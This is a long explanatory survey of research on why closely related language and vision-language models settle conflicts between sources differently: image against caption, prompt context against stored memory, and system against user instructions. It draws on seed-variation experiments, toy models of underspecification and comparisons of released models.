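# Why sibling models trained on similar data settle conflicts between sources in opposite ways

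## What a conflict between sources is and how it is measured

A language model answers questions using parametric memory, which is the information stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and its input, or context. The context can include a passage, a retrieved document, an instruction and, for a vision-language model, a picture. A source conflict occurs when two sources support different answers or require incompatible actions. The model's trust ordering describes which of the two it tends to follow, measured over many conflicts. Sibling models, which share much of their origin, often have opposite trust orderings, and researchers can so far only partly explain why.

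### Three kinds of conflict

A photograph of a dog conflicts with the caption "A photo of a cat". In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) created such conflicts from standard collections of labelled photographs. For each photograph, they picked one of the incorrect labels at random and wrote it into the caption.

Other conflicts set the context against memory. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model has Warsaw in its weights and London in its prompt. Pairing every country with the capitals of the others gave them 62,992 such prompts. A false claim in one bare sentence is a terse conflict, and the same claim in a fluent supporting passage is a coherent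 one. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and added coherent passages of about 120 tokens. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

Instructions can also conflict. A chat model's input includes a system message from the developer who deploys the model and a user message from the person typing. If the system message asks for JSON, a data format that programs read, and the user asks for plain prose, no reply can satisfy both. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) assembled 41 such incompatible pairs (English or Spanish, past tense or present, emojis or none). They tested each pair twice, swapping the instructions between the system and user messages, and used a small program to check which instruction each reply followed.

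In the dog and Poland cases, the sources disagree about a fact, so the question is which source is correct. The JSON case is a conflict between instructions, which can't be true or false. A convention called the instruction hierarchy settles it by ranking the developer's instructions above the user's. A model could be excellent at discarding false captions and still obey every user who contradicts the developer, so a result on one kind of conflict may not carry over to another.

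Even the two factual kinds differ in what an experimenter can adjust. An experimenter can blur the photograph or scramble the caption and watch the answer shift, but can't adjust memory in the same way. The nearest substitute is to pick facts that were common or rare in the training text, as Yu and colleagues did with countries. Memory can also conflict with itself because the training text contained contradictory accounts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this intra-memory conflict.

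What a test measures also depends on how the question is worded. Hua and colleagues told the model which source to report ("What does the caption say?"), so an answer from the other source is a mistake. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) instead asked questions such as "What color is the sky?" about an image of a blue sky paired with a passage describing a gray one. They named no source and treated neither answer as correct. Two studies could therefore report different results for the same model and both be right.

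All of these conflicts are artificial. Augenstein found that knowledge conflicts are rare in the text that real searches return, and warns that synthetic tests exaggerate their importance. That is a good reason not to treat a following rate as a forecast of everyday behaviour, but it is less of a problem when comparing sibling models, because both get the same artificial prompt.

### Two measures

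The following rate is the share of conflicts in which a model's answer matches a given source. Suppose a model receives 200 capital-city conflicts. It gives the false capital from the context in 120 answers, the true one from memory in 60, and something else, such as a third city or a refusal, in 20. Its following rate is 60 per cent for the context and 30 per cent for memory. Excluding the 20 other answers raises the context figure to 67 per cent, so rates from two studies can't be compared without knowing whether each includes such answers. Balp-Straffon and colleagues include them. Their "system compliance rate" is the share of all replies that meet the system's instruction and not the user's.

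A rate does not show how close each decision was. For that, researchers use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible continuations and take the difference in log-probability between the two candidate answers:

s = log P(answer from source A) − log P(answer from source B)

If a model gives London a probability of 0.30 and Warsaw 0.10 after the Poland prompt, then s = log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms, in favour of the context. With probabilities of 0.21 and 0.19, London would still win and the conflict would add as much to the following rate, but s would be only 0.1. The sign of s shows which source the model favours, and its size shows by how much. The formula 1/(1 + e^−s) turns s back into a probability of choosing A over B, which is 75 per cent in the first case and 52.5 per cent in the second.

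Scoring is more complicated when an answer has more than one token. Suppose one candidate is a single token with probability 0.30 and the other is two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The second name has a total probability of 0.20, so it loses. But if we average the log-probabilities over tokens, it wins with −0.80 against −1.20. Barua and colleagues use the average to avoid penalising long answers, while Fouilhé and colleagues score the complete name. Neither method is wrong, but they can produce different winners when the conflict is close.

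Capitalization can seriously distort the measurement. Gemma 3, one of the models that Barua and colleagues audited, begins its replies with a capital letter, so it gave almost no probability to "no" even when it would readily write "No". Across 90 test conflicts, the two candidate answers together had a median probability of about three in a hundred million. A difference between two numbers that small may reflect formatting more than how the model treats its sources. When the researchers started the reply with "The answer is", the median rose to 0.595.

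Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two measures had a correlation of about 0.98 across models for memory, but only 0.73 for the context. The context figure was lower mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which a comparison of two candidates does not capture. In a harder test, Barua and colleagues let models reason before choosing between the two answers, and discarded cases where swapping the option letters changed the choice. The sign of s matched the final choice in 75 to 82 per cent of the remaining cases, and in 82 to 94 per cent of those where s was largest. A small s is therefore weak evidence about what a model will eventually write. The log-probability measure also needs access to a model's probabilities, so in practice it is mostly limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

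### Testing each source alone

A model can answer from memory only if it has learned the fact in question. Suppose two sibling models face the same 100 conflicts about who wrote which book. One has stored 80 of the authors and the other 20, and each answers from memory in half the cases where it has stored the author. They therefore follow memory in 40 and 10 per cent of the conflicts. They appear to have different trust orderings, but they differ only in how much they have read or retained.

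When Fouilhé and colleagues asked for the same facts with no false claim in the prompt, the smaller of their older models recalled no book authors at all. Those models' near-zero rates of following memory on that topic therefore don't measure trust. Whether a model appears to know a fact does depend a little on the measure. By log-probability, the same models ranked the true author above a random wrong one at least half the time. Half is chance, so this proves little, but some of them may know the fact too weakly to give it in a written answer. It seems sensible to test recall with the same measure as the conflict itself.

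For images, the check is to show the model the picture and the caption separately. Barua and colleagues found that models favoured the intended answer in 92 to 96 per cent of cases when shown only the caption, but in only 69 to 91 per cent when shown only the picture, depending on model and dataset. In up to about three in ten conflicts, then, the model did not favour the picture's intended answer even with no caption to contradict it.

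They also ask the question with neither source present, so the same check can measure how far each source shifts the model. Suppose the question alone gives s = −0.5 for "gray" over "blue", since skies are usually blue, and adding the passage moves s to +2.5. The passage's evidence strength is the size of that shift, 3.0. Source weight is how much the model counts a source's evidence when it combines that source with another. A model may follow a caption because the caption is clear and the picture is murky, even if it gives text no more weight than images, so a following rate cannot separate evidence strength from source weight.

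Instructions need the check least, at least when they concern format, because every model that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested obeyed a lone instruction more than 94 per cent of the time, wherever they put it. Their more useful control places both instructions in the user message. Suppose a model follows the JSON instruction 70 per cent of the time when it comes before the opposing one in the user message, and 55 per cent of the time when it is in the system message. The model still follows the system message more often than not, but moving the instruction there has made the model follow it less often, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

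### How developers build the models

Developers train a model in stages, and siblings may share all of them or only some. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and most of its parametric memory comes from this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of the process, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every stage. The institute pretrained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then trained them briefly on long documents. The result of these stages is called a base model.

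Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* follows the common order, for which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives compact definitions:

- Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and good responses.
- Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and pushes the model towards the chosen one.
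- Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers and rewards the good ones. In the version with "verifiable rewards", a fixed rule does the judging in place of a learned judge.

Base models and assistants are not always clearly separate. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, so their base model was trained on both before post-training began. Not every model has a separate system message, either. Gemma 3's chat format inserts the developer's text into the user's turn, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out, so a "system against user" conflict in that model is between two parts of the same message.

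A vision-language model usually starts from a finished language model. A network called the image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a smaller network, the projector or merger, converts those into the form the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the developers first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then trained all three parts together on far more data. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) says that LLaVA, an early open model, also began by training the projector alone, but its image encoder stayed frozen in later training too.

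Most vision-language models place the converted image in the prompt as extra tokens. Llama 3.2, one of the models in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), instead uses cross-attention layers, which give the language model access to image features kept outside the prompt. Two vision-language models can contain the same language model and still differ in encoder, connector and image data.

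### Degrees of kinship

The most closely related siblings are runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten such runs at each of five sizes. The documents are identical across runs, though the software packs them into different sequences. These are the only siblings that share all their training data by design, which leaves chance as the explanation for any difference between them. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters (individual weights), which is tiny by current standards.

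The next group is models with the same base and different post-training. Because they start from the same weights, their pretraining data are the same, even if the developer has not released them. Olmo 3 has a Think version that reasons at length and an Instruct version that answers directly, and all the data for both are public. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that both versions also went through the same first round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples before they branched. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the checkpoints that the Olmo and Apertus developers released after each stage of post-training, which show at what stage a behaviour changes. The Instruct and Reasoning versions of Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, also start from a common base, but *Ministral 3* (2026) describes post-training material that is partly proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect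 the difference in their data.

Models that share only a family name may differ much more in their training. The Pythia models, which *PolyPythias* extends, trained on the same data at every size, but the Ministral 3 models did not. Ministral 3's developers cut a 24-billion-parameter parent down to 14 billion parameters, trained the result to imitate the parent, then cut again to 8 and to 3 billion, moving through the data mix in a single pass. The smaller models inherit weights shaped by earlier portions of the data but train on later portions. Size also changes how many facts a model retains, so any comparison across sizes of how models weigh context against memory needs the single-source check.

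A model's components can also change between generations. The original LLaVA used CLIP as its image encoder. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) describes LLaVA-OneVision as combining a different encoder, SigLIP, with the Qwen2 language model. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) replaced these with RICE-ViT and Qwen3. If two LLaVA generations resolve a conflict in opposite ways, these changes could therefore be a cause, as could differences in training data.

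Many comparisons use models from different developers, which are not strictly siblings, on the presumption that everyone trains on much the same web data. This presumption has some support, since Ettinger and colleagues say their pretraining mix consists largely of the same types of sources as other open recipes. But sources of the same type can contain different documents, and most reinforcement-learning research builds on open-weight models whose developers do not disclose their pretraining data at all. When these models are compared, nobody outside the companies can currently check the assumption that their data is similar.

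## Why similar training data can leave the choice open

Suppose every photograph in a training set has an accurate caption. A vision-language model can then answer questions from the picture or from the caption and make equally few mistakes either way. Training changes the weights only to reduce mistakes, so it doesn't favour either method. The two methods give different answers only when the picture and caption conflict, such as when a photo of a dog is captioned "A photo of a cat", and the model doesn't encounter such a conflict until after training.

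D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the model did not train on. They distinguish this from structural failure, where relying on the wrong cue improves performance on the training data. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn it around lesions they judged cancerous. A retrained classifier should rely on the ink too, whereas reruns of an underspecified procedure can produce models that behave quite differently from each other. A developer can therefore test whether a trust ordering arose by chance by retraining the model with a new seed and checking whether the ordering changes.

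### Two cues that always agree

A model with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the problem. Let x_A be the picture's evidence and x_B the caption's, with +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". The model predicts

ŷ = w_A x_A + w_B x_B

In training, both cues always equal the correct answer y, so the prediction is (w_A + w_B)y and the squared error is (w_A + w_B − 1)². The error is zero whenever the weights sum to 1, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit the data perfectly, as do 0.1 and 0.9. When the cues conflict, with x_A = +1 and x_B = −1, the prediction becomes w_A − w_B, which is +0.8 for the first pair of weights and −0.8 for the second. The two models have opposite trust orderings despite having the same training data and error.

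When the data don't settle the split, initialisation, the weights' random starting values, can. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight according to how much the error changes with it. Here the error changes equally with both weights, so they rise by equal amounts and the gap between them stays the same. Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4. With a different random seed, they could have started at 0.1 and 0.3 and ended at 0.4 and 0.6, and the model would follow the caption.

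The scale of the cues matters too. If the picture's signal is twice as large (x_A = 2y, x_B = y), w_A grows twice as fast as w_B. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.4 and 0.2, so the picture supplies 0.8 of the prediction and the caption 0.2. In general, with scales a and b, cue A supplies a²/(a² + b²) of the prediction. The model here follows the picture in every conflict, although the picture was never more accurate than the caption.

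Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can override the starting values. If the cues have equal scale, a penalty on the squares of the weights is smallest when both weights are 0.5, which leaves conflicts tied. A penalty on absolute values is the same for every split between positive weights when the cues have equal scale. If one cue is larger, that penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the larger cue.

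Networks with several layers multiply weights together, which can greatly amplify a small initial advantage for one cue. Suppose each weight in the toy model is the square of an underlying number, and training adjusts that number. If the cues have equal scale, training preserves the ratio of the two weights rather than their difference. Starting weights of 0.003 and 0.001 end at 0.75 and 0.25, whereas in the plain linear model they would end at 0.501 and 0.499.

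Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. In *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022), many networks given two copies of the same input came to rely on one and ignore the other, and neither copy had an advantage across runs. When the inputs were of different types, the networks favored one type more often than the other. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. A network that starts with weights near zero first learns to use one input alone. Statistics of the dataset determine which input that is, and it need not be the one that reduces the error more.

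### When the cues occasionally disagree

Real training data contain disagreements because websites repeat false claims and some captions describe the wrong picture. The invented numbers below illustrate how much a few such cases can matter.

Take a million training examples in which sources A and B agree 99 per cent of the time. The 990,000 examples where they agree give no reason to prefer either, so the other 10,000 decide the ordering. If A is right in 6,000 of those, a model that always follows A makes 4,000 errors and one that always follows B makes 6,000. Now change 2,000 of the conflicts, so that A is right in only 4,000. Following B has become the better policy, although 99.8 per cent of the data are the same as before. Two developers could easily differ by that much because they used different filters on the same web pages, and any summary of their datasets would look almost identical.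 (Kim and colleagues trained models with inconsistencies at this same 1 per cent rate, an experiment that belongs with the others on pretraining data.)

Language models learn probabilities, so the best prediction in the first dataset gives A's answer 0.6 and B's answer 0.4. The log-probability difference s is then about +0.41, and in the second dataset it is −0.41. A model that swaps these probabilities has a training loss that is higher by only about 0.08 per conflict, and therefore 0.0008 per training example. The data do specify an ordering, but so weakly that the seed may still matter in a training run of finite length.

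The calculation assumes that nothing else in an example indicates which source is right. If most of A's errors come from blurry photographs, the best policy is to follow the caption when the photograph is blurry and follow the photograph otherwise. A model that learns this policy doesn't always rank one source above the other, so there is no single ranking for 2,000 examples to reverse.

### Training again with a different seed

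McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the classic demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT differed.

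In that training data, a sentence usually does imply another that reuses its words. A model can therefore do well either by working out the grammar or by checking for shared words. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then used HANS, a test set that includes cases where checking for shared words gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Chance was 50 per cent, so even the best copies did only modestly better than guessing, and the copies did not divide cleanly into those that used grammar and those that matched words. But *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the more and less successful copies are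 in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

Pretraining seeds matter as well. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The 100 models were about equally accurate at rating how similar two sentences are, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations. Similarly, in *The MultiBERTs* (2021), pairs of models that shared a pretraining seed agreed on 88 per cent of the HANS cases where the shortcut fails, compared with 82 per cent for pairs that did not.

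More recent experiments train small models from scratch on data that two rules explain equally well. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used English questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, and both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

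With all 50 seeds, the model answered the ambiguous questions perfectly. Its answers to the other questions depended on a separate part of the training data, in which it copied statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause such as "who doesn't sing" between the subject and its verb, the model never learned the correct rule. When all of them did, it learned the rule with most seeds. With a mixture, some runs kept switching between rules during training, and those that settled ended near 0 or 100 per cent correct. The data therefore affected how likely the model was to learn each rule, but the seed determined which one it learned in a given run. The copied statements were not questions, so text that contains no conflict can still affect how a model resolves one.

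Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated this with 80 seeds per mixture in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Some models learned the wrong rule even when every copied statement had an interrupting clause. Larger models did not agree more in this experiment. Three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent correct, applying neither rule consistently, while most six-layer models reached 100 per cent and some scored 0.

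Other training choices interact with the seed. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or met neither condition. The test strings had equal numbers but were not properly nested. Of the 90 three-layer models, 20 almost always accepted these strings, as the counting rule requires, and 13 rejected at least 90 per cent of them, as the nesting rule requires. These 90 models also differed in number of attention heads and in weight decay, a form of regularisation, so the seed was not the only cause. Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. Regularisation helps settle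 the choice, as in the two-cue model, but which rule it favours is much harder to predict here.

Eighteen of the one-layer models judged the test strings by the first parenthesis alone. They had not used this rule on the training data, where it would have failed. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from an early phase of training. If so, a conflict can make a model use a rule that ordinary testing would never reveal.

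The closest experiment on the choice between context and memory is in Nguyen and Reddy (2024), *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. A small transformer saw 100 labelled items, then one of them again without its label, and had to supply the label. It could copy the label from earlier in the input or recall it from previous training examples, and both methods always gave the right answer. Networks memorised the labels and never learned to use the context when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 distinct items, but they did learn to use it when the set had far more. The researchers then trained about 250 networks near the threshold, each with a different random seed. Some soon learned to use the context and others never did, with few in between.

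They explain this as a race between learning to use the context and memorising. The time a network needs to learn to use the context is roughly proportional to N e^−β₀, where N is the number of items in the context and β₀ is how strongly the network initially matches identical items. The seed sets β₀, and lowering β₀ by 0.5 makes this learning take about 1.65 times as long. Memorising reduces the remaining error, which slows this learning further. If the network finishes memorising first, it has no error left from which to learn to use the context.

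Nguyen and Reddy tested networks on new items, which could be answered only from the context, and on familiar items missing from the context, which could be answered only from memory. They never showed a network a context that contradicted its memory. A network that has learned to use only one source would presumably follow it in a conflict. Released language models can use both, so the open question is how they weigh the two.

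When two cues always agree in training, the variety of the data, rather than chance, can determine which one a model follows. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), a general rule and the identity of particular tokens always indicated the same answer during training. When the researchers reversed the pairing, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies kept following the rule.

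### Does chance explain the differences between released models?

These experiments show that the same data can produce opposite trust orderings, but not that chance explains any particular pair of released models. Most of the experiments use tiny networks and deliberately ambiguous data, whereas released siblings usually differ in training data or architecture as well as random seed.

Chance also appears to matter less in larger models, at least for some behaviours. Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the top layers of two Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times per mixture. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, only some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the right format, while all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did. But this skill has a right answer, and a larger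 model has no similar reason to converge when both rules fit the data.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied tendencies that are closer to a trust ordering: 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three random seeds. Changing the seed considerably altered the strength of some biases, but the models' overall patterns of bias depended mainly on their base model. This is good evidence that random variation in fine-tuning is not the main cause. It is much weaker evidence about random variation in pretraining, because models with the same base also share the effects of its pretraining seed, and nobody pretrained either base model again with a different one.

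The evidence from repeated pretraining is mixed. Van der Wal and colleagues found language modelling "largely stable" across the PolyPythias seeds, with some exceptions, but an underspecified procedure would also produce stable average performance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds give to each next token. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed least on infrequent tokens and on content words such as nouns. The answers in factual conflicts are mostly content words, so one would expect seeds to affect them.

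Comparing a single copy of each of two models can't show whether they differ because of their training recipes or by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that any claim that one recipe beats another assumes the same recipe would score the same twice. On its benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone implied a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Trust orderings could vary even more between runs. If seeds cluster at opposite extremes, as they did in the grammar experiments, even a gap of 90 points between two siblings might be due to chance. Three seeds per model may be too few to reveal this, because if 30 per cent of seeds go the other way, three runs will all agree 37 per cent of the time.

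No published study seems to have retrained models with new seeds to measure their default trust ordering in any of the three conflicts treated here. Hua and colleagues used three seeds in their work on images and captions, but only to group a model's internal representations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared eight finished models on system and user messages. For conflicts between context and memory, *ReCon* (2026) comes closer, with three training seeds for each of two models. Its large advantages over rival training methods far exceeded the variation between seeds. Deliberate training on conflicts can therefore outweigh the effect of the seed, but this result doesn't show how much the ordering varies without such training.

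The experiment would take fairly little compute for conflicts between context and memory, because the PolyPythias models are already public. A researcher could check which capitals each model knows, then give the "capital of Poland is London" prompt and its many variants to all ten seeds of each size. The other two conflicts would need new training runs, because the PolyPythias models don't take images and weren't trained on system messages.

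## Released models compared: image against text

Repeated training runs of vision-language models are lacking, so the evidence on how they settle conflicts between image and text comes mostly from comparing released models. An early comparison concluded that these models rely too much on text. Later comparisons found many models that favour the image, and several found sibling models that favour opposite sources.

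### Ten models and "blind faith in text"

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models on everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each image came with a text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the false texts as short, fluent descriptions, so the conflicts are coherent. For web pages, the false text was page code naming the wrong brand, a trick that phishing sites use. Each text followed a warning that the text might contain errors.

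Their text preference ratio is the number of answers that match the text divided by the number that match either source. It includes only cases where the model had given different answers to the picture alone and the text alone, so it already includes the single-source check.

On everyday photographs with false descriptions, the ratio ranged from 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 86 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and exceeded 50 per cent for seven of the ten models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79 per cent with no added text to 29 per cent with false descriptions. Deng and colleagues called the pattern "blind faith in text".

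The phrase fits some of these models much better than others. Across the four tasks, the ratio exceeds 50 per cent in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and task. It exceeds 50 per cent for eight of the ten models on mathematical figures, but for only three on web pages.

Sibling models sometimes had very different ratios. On the photographs, Claude Haiku had a ratio of 83 per cent, while its larger relative, Claude Sonnet, had 10 per cent. GPT-4o mini had 52 per cent and GPT-4o had 27. Neither developer has published its training data, so it is only an assumption that the models in each pair learned from similar data. The three sizes of LLaVA-NeXT all favoured the text, but less so as size increased, with ratios of 86, 74 and 68 per cent at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

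### Asking for the picture or the caption

Deng and colleagues always asked about the picture, so a model that always followed the picture would have scored well. Hua and colleagues gave four 7-billion-parameter models their mismatched photographs and captions, and asked about either the photograph or the caption. The models chose from five options, which included both sources' labels.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favoured the image. They lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image, mostly because they named what was in the image instead. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the text on two of the five datasets, ImageNet100 and a set of bird photographs whose captions gave the wrong colour. On those two, it often answered from the caption when the question was about the image.

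LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision are two generations of the same project, so here relatives have opposite leanings.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-VL, leaned differently on different photographs. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| Question about | Pascal VOC | ImageNet100 | Bird colours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the image | 91.7 | 88.3 | 59.4 | 34.5 | 31.4 |
| the caption | 86.0 | 86.6 | 78.1 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

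We can roughly measure the model's bias towards image or text by averaging how often it gives the image's answer across the two questions. This assumes that every error was the other source's answer, which is close to what Hua and colleagues found. On Pascal VOC, the model gave the image's answer in 91.7 per cent of conflicts when asked about the image and 14.0 per cent when asked about the caption, an average of 53 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 34.5 and 1.7 per cent, an average of 18 per cent. The same model therefore had almost no bias on Pascal VOC and a strong bias towards text on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so part of the difference may come from weaker visual evidence rather than from the weight the model gives each source.

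### More siblings on opposite sides

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) reports one of the widest gaps between models. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7 per cent on CLEVR-CONFLICT, the paper's dataset of controlled conflicts. The two models come from different developers, so the similarity of their training data is only assumed.

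Tests have repeatedly found that LLaVA-v1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT, favours text over images. In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter version followed the text in 78 per cent of conflicts and the image in 7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,000 conflicts between a picture and a text, on topics such as counting, colour and sport. Language models wrote the false texts, which matched the picture except on the point in question. Each question offered two answers. The researchers asked it twice with the answers swapped, and discarded cases where the model picked the same letter both times. Every model scored above 95 per cent when given only one source, so trouble reading the picture or the text explains little of the result.

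When image and text conflicted, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 78 per cent of cases and the image in 15 per cent. Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, followed the text in 35 per cent and the image in 52 per cent. Preference also differed by size within InternVL3, where the 9-billion-parameter model tended to follow the text and the 14-billion-parameter model tended to follow the image.

The next table puts five pairs on Deng and colleagues' scale: the share of text-following answers among those that followed either source.

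| Siblings | Test | Text share, first model | Text share, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku | Deng and colleagues, photographs | 10% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Deng and colleagues, photographs | 27% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 40% | 84% |
| InternVL3-14B, InternVL3-9B | Zhang and colleagues | 45% | 59% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B | Zhang and colleagues | 74% | 85% |

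In the last row, both LLaVA generations favour the text over the image. LLaVA-OneVision still relies on the text less than the other model does, but in Hua and colleagues' results it favoured the image.

In all five families that Zhang and colleagues tested at several sizes, the larger models followed the picture more often, but this pattern does not hold for every family. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) altered the text of physics and chemistry questions so that it contradicted the accompanying picture. Qwen2-VL favoured the picture at 7 billion parameters and the text at 72 billion. GPT-4o mini favoured the text, while the larger GPT-4o favoured the picture.

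### Models that also take sound

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that accept sound as well as pictures and text. In each of 1,000 conflicts, the picture, the recording and a one-sentence text supported three different answers. The question named no source: "Which option best describes what this example is mainly about?"

Eight of the ten models chose the picture's answer more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82 per cent of cases. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 chose the text's answer in 52 per cent of cases, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni were among the eight, so the Qwen models apparently switched from favouring pictures to favouring text between generations.

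But when Yan and colleagues left out the recording, all ten models favoured the picture. Qwen3-Omni rarely followed the recordings, yet including one switched its preference from the picture to the text. Which of two sources a model trusts more can evidently change when a third is present.

Most of these tests use photographs, so a lean towards pictures could be a lean towards things shown rather than stated. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The picture was a photograph, say of a cat, in half of its 8,000 conflicts, and an image of a sentence such as "A cat is involved here" in the other half. The sound was likewise either a real recording or a spoken claim. Five models answered open questions, and another model judged which sources each answer matched.

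Following the picture alone was the most common outcome in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and condition. Both exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni with images of written sentences. When the sound was a spoken claim, this model followed photographs in 50 per cent of cases and written sentences in 13 per cent. With written sentences, it took no side in 60 per cent of cases, either declining to answer or reporting the content of both sources. Gemma 4 showed the opposite pattern when the picture came first in the prompt, following written sentences about 76 per cent of the time and photographs between 55 and 62 per cent.

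Piao and colleagues also tested the Thinking version of Qwen3-Omni, which reasons before it answers, and it followed the picture most often in all four conditions. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the Instruct version leaned towards the text. The two versions are close siblings, but the tests used different questions, answer formats and material, so the contrast is weak evidence about the models themselves.

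### Why the headline results disagree

The same model can favour the image in one study and the text in another. Qwen2-VL-7B had a text share of 29 per cent on Deng and colleagues' photographs and 84 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' test. GPT-4o mini's text share was 52 per cent in the first and 39 per cent in the second. The ranking of the two models therefore reversed, even though both tests used photographs from COCO, a standard collection.

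One difference between the two studies is how they worded the question. Deng and colleagues asked about the picture and warned that the text might be wrong, while Zhang and colleagues' main test gave no reason to distrust either source. The warning may not explain why Qwen2-VL favoured the picture in the first study, because explicit instructions affect this model less than one might expect. When Deng and colleagues changed "focus on the text" to "focus on the image", its average text preference ratio fell only from 16.8 to 14.2 per cent. In Zhang and colleagues' test, telling it to rely on the picture raised its rate of following the picture from 15 to only 32 per cent.

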